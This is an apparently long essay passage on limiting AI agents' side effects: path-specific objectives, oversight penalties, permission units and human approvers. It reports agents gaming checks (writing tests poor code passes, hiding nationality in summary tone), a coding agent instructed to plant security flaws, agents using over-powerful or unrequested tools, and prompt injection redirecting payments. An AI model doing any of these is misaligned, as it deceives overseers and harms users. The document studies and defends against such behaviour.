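Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change what the system gains from its effects on people. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs are one example. Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration and ā a default action, such as doing nothing. An ordinary system maximises the reward that follows from a, including any reward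 that comes through changes in Z. With a path-specific objective, it maximises

U(a, Z_ā)

which is the reward that a would bring if Z developed as it would have done under ā. The objective thus counts the effects of a along some causal paths but not along those that pass through Z.

In their example, a system wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. A short path beside a river gives 10, but taking it achieves nothing while a person is standing in the way. The system can also push the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the path. An ordinary system pushes the person and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. The path-specific system calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

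If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific system takes the short path. It responds to where the person is but has no incentive to move them. A system that tried never to affect the person would be less flexible, and one that tried to keep the person in the same place might interfere with them.

The path-specific objective does not prevent side effects, so Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions without a motive to influence it are unlikely to do harm. Their simulation of an article recommender shows why stability is needed. The simulated users were designed to grow more interested in whatever topics they saw. The objective slowed the drift in their preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects that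 extend beyond a single step, so the designer has to simulate the default or approximate it, for example by freezing Z at its present value.

Applied to the office, the technician's decision would be Z and sending no email would be ā. A penalty and a path-specific objective can then protect against different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā) − β · d(a, Z_a)

The reward excludes what the AI agent gains through the technician, but the penalty includes the harm that comes through the technician. In each of two example cases, the technician switches off the cooling with probability 0.8, so the penalty is 8/3 with β = 1. In the first case, the company wants to save electricity and rewards the AI agent with 6 if the cooling goes off. In the second, it rewards the AI agent with 1 for sending a routine notice, which the technician may misread as a request for a shutdown.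 Doing nothing scores 0.

| Method | Email sent to get the cooling switched off | Notice that the technician may misread |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 4.8 − 2.67 = 2.13 | 1 − 2.67 = −1.67 |
| Path-specific objective only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 − 2.67 = −2.67 | 1 − 2.67 = −1.67 |

The AI agent has a reason to avoid both the deliberate shutdown and the careless notice only when the penalty and the path-specific objective are combined. The penalty alone permits the shutdown because the reward outweighs it, and the path-specific objective alone permits the notice.

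The combination has drawbacks. Since the penalty depends on the technician, the AI agent has a new reason to influence the technician in order to keep the penalty low. That is harmless if the AI agent adds "leave the cooling on" to its notice, but it might also lead the AI agent to hide information that would justify a shutdown. Some of an office AI agent's legitimate work also involves getting people to do things. If the company removed every reward that came through a technician's decision, the AI agent would gain nothing by arranging a necessary repair. Someone would have to list the decisions that the AI agent may try to influence, which means drawing a boundary through the causal graph instead of the boundary in time that earlier theories drew.

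### Penalties for language-model agents

The original formulas are hard to apply to an AI agent in an office. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that exact relative reachability was unworkable beyond gridworlds, since it requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other. Attainable utility preservation requires the best achievable value of each auxiliary goal, which nobody can calculate for an environment that includes emails and technicians.

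Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace these values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. Each overseer i gives a score q_i to every action that the AI agent proposes and to a cautious default action a₀. The penalty is the total difference:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

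The system chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the AI agent's own score for the action. The weight λ has the same role as β, but after each step the system adds η(ℓ − α) to it, where ℓ is the observed loss, α is the loss rate the operator will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. This avoids having to choose a fixed weight in advance, and Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below.

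One test of the method used 300 real programming problems and a coding agent that was secretly instructed, about half the time, to put a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Without oversight, the system deployed a flawed patch in 55.0% of cases and solved 29.0% of the problems. With a target of 5%, it deployed flawed patches in 5.0% of cases but solved only 14.3% of the problems, not much above the 12.0% it solved by always choosing the default. By contrast, in a text-based adventure game that records ethical violations, a target of 15% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

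These results show that a penalty of this kind can restrain a language-model agent, but the penalty no longer compares simulated futures. Overseers who read Monday's email would have to realise that a technician might act on it and ruin the disks. The proof also assumes that the default action is harmless and that someone observes the loss. A bounded delay in observing the loss weakens the guarantee only slightly, so the method could cope with a failure that appears on Thursday. But someone would still have to trace the failure to Monday's email, and Overman and Bayati consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

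A penalty can also target a known kind of harm directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) penalised language-model agents for harming absent third parties. The penalty reduced the harmful share of the favours the agents did one another from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the rate of favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents avoid harm without a penalty, by measuring how much fuel they will use to avoid killing animals not mentioned in their task.

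The method in *MONA* is closer to path-specific objectives. It trains a model to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. An AI agent trained this way would receive its whole reward for Monday's email on Monday, so it would get no further reward from the shutdown itself. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that poor code could pass, while MONA produced better programs.

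The overseer's judgement must not depend on what happens next, even in a simulation. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on them from the summaries. Ordinary training taught it to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the step-by-step method prevented this. But when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the summaries, the hidden signals returned. The model had learned to influence the simulated decision-maker. A penalty that relies on a simulated technician could have the same weakness if an AI agent learned to write messages that the simulation wrongly treats as harmless. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. For emails, that may be less than the whole task, and may sometimes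 be only a single message.

Other researchers have returned to a fixed boundary. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests AI agents on 201 office tasks and defines a side effect as any change the agent makes with its tools that the user did not authorise. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs had side effects, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. They did worst when a request was ambiguous, making a change before asking for clarification in 38.8% of those runs. An instruction to confirm changes first reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but they also completed fewer tasks.

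Software can run this test by comparing each tool call with a list of permitted changes, so the test needs no simulated future and gives the same result every time. It measures compliance with permissions, not harm. It would record no side effect if the user had authorised Monday's email, even though the clinic lost its records, and it would record one if the user had not authorised the email, even if the technician had ignored it.

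## What one permission should cover

Anyone who writes a list of permitted changes has to decide how much each entry allows. A permission unit is what one grant of permission covers. In systems used or proposed in 2026, the unit may be a whole tool, a tool with fixed arguments, a resource such as a bank account, a declared effect or an entire session.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the choice with one call, `send_money(recipient, amount)`. A user asks an AI agent to pay $100 to BillPay, but an attacker has planted text in something the agent reads, telling it to send the $100 to Mallory instead. This attack, called prompt injection, works when a model follows instructions in text it should treat only as information. The table shows how five possible grants would handle the payment to Mallory and a second payment to BillPay that the agent makes by mistake.

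| Permission unit | Example of a grant | $100 to Mallory | Second $100 to BillPay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | May call `send_money` | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tool with set arguments | May call `send_money(BillPay, 100)` once | Refused | Refused |
| Resource | May pay BillPay from the office account | Refused | Allowed |
| Declared effect | May make payments that the company can reverse | Allowed if reversible | Allowed if reversible |
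| Session | May spend $100 in total on this task | Allowed if it comes first | Refused |

Each unit of permission resembles a view of action. Permission for a whole tool covers the basic action, the call, regardless of what the AI agent does by making it. Permission for particular arguments is closer to Goldman's fine-grained view, on which sending money and sending money to BillPay are different actions, so permission for one need not cover the other. A resource permission for the office account applies to any tool that takes money from it, much as a coarse-grained theorist counts one event however people describe it. Permission for a declared effect is closest to the extended view because it includes a result in the description of the call, but the software must decide before the result exists, so it relies on a forecast. A session permission covers a whole course of activity, like baking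 a cake, and one call is often not enough to show whether the AI agent has kept to it.

### Checking the tool or its arguments

In Li and colleagues' system, a separate language model writes the permissions before the task begins. It receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, so planted text cannot influence it. For the payment, it fixes the recipient, the amount and the number of uses. If the recipient's account number is in a bill, the permission lists the bill as the only acceptable source. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against these permissions. If the AI agent needs a step that the original permissions left out, another isolated model can approve it.

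To test how narrow a grant should be, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised and 227 legitimate calls. A grant for the tool alone let through 89.1% of the unauthorised calls. Adding a check on the source of the arguments reduced this to 81.1%, then a check on the stage of the task reduced it to 41.4%, and finally a limit on the number of uses reduced it to 1.8%. The software admitted every legitimate call at each step. But the researchers had themselves added wrong-stage calls and repeated calls to the test, so the size of each reduction partly reflects how many violations of each kind they included.

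A second experiment gives better evidence that arguments matter. With the model Llama 3.3 70B and no defence, 45.4% of attacks succeeded. The full system reduced this to 5.1%, but without the checks on arguments the rate was 24.0%. The experiment also showed that a rigid list reduces the number of tasks completed. Without the model that could approve extra steps, attacks succeeded about as rarely as with the full system, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence.

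Five unauthorised calls passed every check. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the recipient matched the request exactly. Fixing a call's arguments can hold an AI agent to the user's request, but it can't detect a mistake in that request. The system also did worse against attacks that unfold over many steps. With the model Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

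AI agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare. Annotators had identified the smallest set of tools needed for each request. A request for a bank balance needs one call, but an agent might also fetch the transaction history and card details. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. They called almost no extra tools when the request was precise, but 2.7 times the necessary number when it was vague.

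Of the five instructions Zhang and colleagues tried, only an exact list of permitted tools removed excess tool use without making the models miss tools they needed. When the researchers added extra tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number. A list that is slightly too long therefore protects the user much less than an exact one.

An exact list is hard to write for a vague request because the user may not have decided what they want. Human judges considered 93.3% of the excess calls unwanted when the request was precise, but only 63.9% when it was vague. A system that refused every excess call would block some that users would have welcomed.

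### Granting access to a resource

A user who wants an AI agent to create one calendar event often has to let it read and change all the other events too. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) replaces this with permissions that pair a resource with an action, such as creating events in June. Each application supplies a function that translates a call and its arguments into the resources the call needs. The software subtracts what the user has granted from what the call needs, and allows the call if nothing is left. In a browser, the same permissions determine which parts of a web page the agent can see.

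The application's developer decides how finely to divide the resources. A request to read events from 1 January to 15 February could require permission for 46 separate days, or for all of January and February. For `send_money`, a bank could define each recipient as a separate resource within an account. A user could then approve a regular supplier once instead of approving every payment, at the risk of paying a bill twice.

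This approach depends on the translation being correct. If the function translates a call as needing only January when the call also reads part of February, the software will let the call read more than the user authorised. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a game and a flight booking but do not measure how often it makes mistakes or interrupts people, so its results cannot be compared with those for set arguments.

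Resources are also limited to what the application controls. For Monday's email, a mail application could list the mailbox and the technician's address as resources, but not the cooling, which it doesn't control.

### Powerful tools and quick approvals

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two figures that seem to favour narrower permissions. In one study, 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. According to another source, users of a coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests.

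*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in scenarios that each offered six tools capable of completing the task, three of them with wider powers than it needed. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the employee database. The researchers made the ordinary tools fail with temporary errors and counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but 64.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

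The errors account for much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The 30% figure therefore doesn't measure how often AI agents choose overly powerful tools when everything works. It does show that permission to use several tools is riskier when some of them are unreliable.

One possible remedy is to tell the AI agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added this information to the tool descriptions and reran the 544 scenarios on eight models. It reduced the rate of over-privileged tool selection by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not reduce it. But most models only delayed using a powerful tool until they had tried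 each ordinary one once, although a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool helped more. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, which still leaves a large role for enforced permissions.

The 93% figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and describes users of the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

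The August article describes a more informative experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product. But the decline suggests that making permissions finer by asking users more questions may make them less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

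The same company's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were evidently reading them. It may therefore work better to have people judge plans and leave software to check individual calls.

Instead of relying on human approval, Claude Code can use a classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action. It treats a chain of joined commands as one action and judges a script by what the script would do. In the experiment with testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In earlier tests reported by Anthropic, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something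 the user had said as consent. A user who asks Claude to clean up a set of code changes has agreed to the cleanup but not to overwriting shared history, even if that is one way to do it.

### Whether an action can be undone

Permissions can also depend on the effects that a developer declares for a tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four hints that developers can attach to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy something, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Each missing hint defaults to the riskier answer. Software should not rely on hints from an untrusted source, because a tool marked as read-only might still delete files.

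Three of the hints are easy to set for `send_money`, because the tool changes something, is unsafe to repeat and affects people outside the company. It is less clear whether a payment destroys anything, since it adds an entry to a ledger but takes money out of an account. None of the hints indicates whether the company could get its money back.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes that address this question directly:

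| Class | What can be recovered | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed outside the AI agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
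| R4, irreversible | The effect cannot be recalled or compensated | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or organization the AI agent acts for can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deliberately sending information to an outsider fails the last condition no matter how good the company's backups are, because deleting the message does not make the reader forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every intended disclosure to outsiders in R4 and do not let a company assign it to a lower class.

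Under these definitions, a payment could be R2 if the bank guaranteed refunds for a fixed fee, R3 if a refund required the recipient's agreement, and R4 if the money could not be recovered. The rules can take arguments into account, so a transfer between two of the company's own accounts might be in a lower class than a payment to Mallory.

Monday's email went to an outside contractor, so it would be in R4. Somebody would have had to approve it and might have noticed the problem with the disks. But a lunch invitation to the same contractor would also be in R4, because the class depends on whether information leaves the company, not on what a technician may do after reading it.

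#### Comparison with the hints

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools to compare the classes with the protocol's hints. They translated the hints into classes by putting read-only tools in R0 and any other tools that deal with the outside world in R4. The remaining tools went into R3 if they were destructive and R1 if they were not. No combination of hints corresponded to R2.

Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 had a different class in the registry. The hints gave a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. In 61 cases, the difference determined whether the AI agent would have to ask for permission. Under the hints, the agent would have skipped 20 requests that the registry required and made 41 that the registry did not require.

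These are disagreements rather than errors in the hints, because the registry's labels are only drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance. Sufi, a co-author, was the only person to review a sample of them, and rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving AI suggestions in batches. Of the 148 ratings, only 75 matched the registry and 67 were higher. Because Sufi disagreed with about half of the labels even with AI suggestions, the 118 differences don't establish which system classifies tools better. The choice of system does affect how often people have to approve something.

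Tests of actual recovery are more reliable evidence. In one, an AI agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. So an edit that the company could have undone perfectly at 10:14 may be harder to undo by noon, although the call has not changed. Bennett's point that an event can gain new properties after it is over applies here too, and a class fixed at the time of the call cannot reflect those later properties.

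#### What the replay found

Waghmare and Sufi also used recordings of 2,158 benchmark runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work out where different policies would have required approval. Of these runs, 1,209 were ordinary and 949 were ones in which someone had planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could connect its success with a particular call.

The main policy under test was a session guard that requires approval for calls in R2, R3 and R4. Once the AI agent has read any data, the guard also reclassifies as R4 every call that could send data outside the company, unless the destination is on an approved list.

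| Policy | Attack calls that needed approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Separate reading from writing | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard that treats web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard covered 11 more attacks than the read/write policy and added only nine requests in the ordinary runs. That is a good trade-off, but the researchers had hoped the guard would reduce the number of requests. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the AI agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request.

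All 11 extra attacks involved web visits, which can leak data if the AI agent puts private information into the address it requests. When the researchers treated these visits as ordinary reading, the advantage disappeared. The improvement therefore came from treating one supposedly read-only tool as able to send data out, and a simpler policy that did the same might have achieved much of the gain.

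The replay has other limits. It used one older model and the 29 attacks that were easiest to trace. The researchers classified the benchmark's 106 functions by their own judgment. They did not rerun the AI agents, so the results do not show what would have happened after a pause. They also did not test whether a person would have refused the calls.

### Limits on a whole session

Some risks are not visible in any single tool call. The writer Simon Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an AI agent with all three into stealing data, even if each tool is harmless by itself. Model Context Protocol concludes that risk is a property of the session, since users often combine tools from different sources.

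An AI agent can also overspend through calls that are each acceptable. If a company allows payments of up to $100, the agent can spend $1,000 in ten calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and chooses the single tool call as the unit for authorisation decisions. But it names limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main problems that existing systems leave unsolved.

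The proposal for elastic least privilege by Parkinson and colleagues puts a price on the authority that an AI agent holds during a session. Authority to read might have a weight of 1, to write 3, and to administer 9. The AI agent pays for each minute that it holds extra authority, out of a budget that slowly refills. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

total weight × 1 / (1 − φ)

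Here φ is the fraction of three dangerous properties that the session already has: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a means of changing or sending things outside. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request whatever the budget. The properties stay with the session after the authority expires, because the AI agent may still have the information in its context.

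This rule would stop the payment to Mallory if the AI agent had already read an outside email and the company's private accounts. It would also stop the payment to BillPay, which the user wanted, unless someone approved an exception. The proposal includes a simulated example but no experiment, so we don't know how often the rule would interrupt ordinary office work. Parkinson and colleagues accept that a time-based budget offers little protection against a disclosure that takes seconds. For harm that can't be undone, they recommend a ban or separate approval for each use.

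### Choosing a unit

Narrower units of permission catch more problems, but each has a drawback. Fixing the arguments in advance can block a necessary step that nobody anticipated, and session limits can block a payment because of an unrelated email. If the system asks the user instead of refusing, the user may stop reading the requests carefully.

Requiring permission for more actions can stop fewer attacks if it makes users less attentive. If users refused 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, a policy that required permission for all 29 attacks in the replay would stop roughly four, and one that required it for 18 would stop two or three. If the broader policy tired users enough that they refused fewer than 8.4% of dangerous requests, it would stop fewer attacks than the narrower one. Nine extra requests in 1,209 runs would hardly tire users that much, but requiring permission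 for every email and payment might.

Fine units are therefore best used in checks that software can make without asking anyone. For a payment or an outside message, one permission should cover a single use with a fixed recipient and a fixed amount or purpose. For reading, and for edits that the company can reliably undo, a resource permission is precise enough and interrupts people less. A session limit should also apply to both, to catch accumulated spending and dangerous combinations. People would approve the plan and the exceptions, and software would check each call against what they had approved.

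None of these units can account for the technician's decision, because the technician had not yet made it when the AI agent sent Monday's email. A company can cover the risk of a poor decision by requiring approval for all requests to change equipment, but it would also have to review the many requests that technicians handle sensibly.

Existing studies cannot settle the choice between units, because they use different tasks and count different things. Waghmare and Sufi call for live trials that measure completed tasks, approval requests and harm. Such a trial could randomly assign the same office tasks to different permission units, with the same AI agent throughout. Independent raters would decide in advance which calls were authorised. The comparison would then be between the total costs per task:

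harm + cost of interruptions + cost of wrongly refused calls

Serious harm may be too rare to measure directly. If it occurred in one task in 1,000 and a finer unit halved the rate, a trial would need about 47,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would therefore have to plant unauthorised calls, as in the experiment with testers, and unusual but legitimate ones. They would also have to follow each message and payment after the call finished, to see whether the recipient acted on the message or returned the money. If they stopped recording when the mail server accepted Monday's email, they would count the email as a success.

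## How freely people act when an AI agent works through them

Hart and Honoré's rule depends on how informed and independent the person in between was. In the cooling example, each technician's knowledge was a given. With real people, it has to be established from evidence, as does their independence, and the evidence differs for people an AI agent hires, people it advises, and people who approve its work.

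### People who take paid tasks

RentAHuman is a marketplace that opened in February 2026. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), AI agents can post tasks there, choose workers and pay them. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol or the site's own programming interface, and the site holds the payment until the work is finished. By December, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

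Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Two coders independently judged whether each listing was relevant to security and agreed closely (κ = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most listings were not relevant, but a minority sought help with abuses such as fraud and impersonation. The median price was $25 per worker.

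About a third of the listings, 99 of 303, came through the software channels rather than the website. The number posted by AI agents could be higher or lower, since people can use those channels too and software can operate a website. Workers had even less information about who was posting, because the site described the poster as "human" on 300 of the listings, including all 99. The listings also gave the immediate task but not its purpose. A request to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours looks the same however the information will be used.

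Even careful readers can struggle to infer a task's purpose from its listing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes an AI agent's listing for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Mehta and Deshkumar's coders classed what appears to be the same listing as relevant to security.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, gathered a larger sample of 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and analysed the 779 that asked a worker to do something. Two coders recorded what each listing required, and a third settled their disagreements. Nearly half the listings required action in the physical world, and 30.9% required workers to prove their identity. The table compares listings by the requester type in the site's records and leaves out 31 labelled "other".

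| Requirement | All 779 listings | 72 with an agent or bot label | 676 with a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo as proof | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated work, checks or availability | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

The differences between the last two columns are weak evidence about AI agents. The 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and leaving out the name with the most listings reversed the difference in repeated checks. A label also doesn't prove that an AI agent acted on its own.

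Krook argues that an AI agent that hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving a car, moving objects or smelling whether food has gone off. This is a serious problem for permission systems. Suppose the company denies its AI agent all access to the cooling controls but lets it spend $50 on a marketplace. The agent can then post any task that someone will do for $50, including going to the server room. To restore the original restriction, the company would have to limit what the agent may ask people to do, as well as how much it may spend.

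This reach depends on whether anyone takes the job. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. Workers may also drop out. Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* retells how Reece Rogers, a *Wired* writer, agreed to deliver flowers to Anthropic for $110. Rogers then learned that the delivery was a marketing stunt for an AI start-up and stopped replying. The AI agent sent ten follow-up messages and then wrote to his work email, without success. But Rogers was a reporter looking for a story, and someone who needed the $110 might have delivered the flowers.

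The hired worker's position differs from that of all four technicians. Nobody forces the worker to accept, so the choice is fairly free, but the worker may know very little about what the task is for. The AI agent also supplies the motive by paying, which is a form of inducement on Hart and Honoré's account.

### People who receive advice

Research on AI advice began with short texts that everyone in a group read. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) asked people to roll a die at home and report the result, so nobody could check an individual report. Some participants first read advice that encouraged honesty or dishonesty, written by a person or by a language model. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) describes a related experiment with GPT-2, an early language model. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) summarise the 2024 result in *People prefer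 AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, writing that advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or AI.

These participants had seen the die and knew that reporting another number was a lie, so they were not ignorant of anything important. The result fits Feinberg's view that one person can cause another's voluntary act.

Maier and colleagues tested conversations instead of fixed texts. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

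Participants found the AI adviser much more trustworthy and convincing than the human one, but its advice made no clear difference to how much they donated. The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence that AI advice had no effect compared with no advice is fairly weak, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

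The conversations suggest that the advice had little effect because the AI adviser adapted to the participants. It endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged only £36.70.

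An AI agent with a task to complete may behave differently from the researchers' model, which was told to keep to the topic but was not given a donation to aim for. The office AI agent's goal was to have the cooling turned off, and its email also counted as a work order. None of these experiments gave the AI system that kind of authority, so they probably understate how often a technician would comply. The results are also mixed. Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice led to more generous behaviour in economic games than AI advice did.

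### People who approve an AI agent's work

A person who approves a tool call decides whether the model's output is executed, so they can prevent every later effect by refusing. They also have a clear duty to look for mistakes. Experiments show that approvers often miss errors without realising it, even though their role ought to make them the best informed of the three groups.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent on six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

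Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone to the repair. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

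Experts can also give up a correct judgement. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians questions about skin conditions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations and could change their own. In 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI system was wrong:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the correct answer | Gave it up |
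|---|---|---|
| None supported the AI system's answer | 23 | 2 |
| At least one supported it | 8 | 15 |

The physicians resisted nearly every wrong answer that seemed to lack support, so they were not deferring blindly. But checking the evidence did not protect them from wrong answers whose evidence looked good. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions in the second row may also have been harder.

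Other studies found the same weakness with different tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's top two answers to difficult questions helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors in an AI agent's record of its steps. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

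These findings complicate the case for having people approve plans and leaving individual calls to software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan is therefore useful only if the software holds the agent to it.

An approval in a log is good evidence that someone could have refused, but poor evidence that they understood what they were allowing. Their own confidence that they understood adds little. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, many approvals are therefore free and deliberate but not informed.

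### Why people are not conduits

These people use their own judgment, so an AI agent does not simply act through them as it acts through a mail server. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI system's answers. They had already formed their own answers, and they corrected 110 mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects, compared with 16.7% for beginners. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before seeing how their first three solutions had done, and 18 of 35 afterwards.

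Some people also choose not to find out whether an AI's work is correct. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed AI users before the experiment, and one said of accepting work unchecked, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good". That person is in a different position from a technician who believes a false inventory. Calling both of them conduits would excuse someone who had the time and ability to check and decided not to.

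In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators decided how much to punish people who had made selfish or generous choices, some of whom had read advice first. According to Maier and colleagues, the source of the advice affected judgements of responsibility but not how much the evaluators would pay to punish selfishness. This finding does not support the idea that an AI adviser takes the blame away, though it concerns how people assign blame rather than how freely the advised person chose.

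### What the person would have done if informed

One way to replace a general verdict on intermediaries is to ask, case by case, whether the person would have acted the same if told what the AI agent knew. Let m be the message the person received, and let k be the facts bearing on the harm that the AI agent had in its context when it made the call. Then:

information gap = P(act | m) − P(act | m and k)

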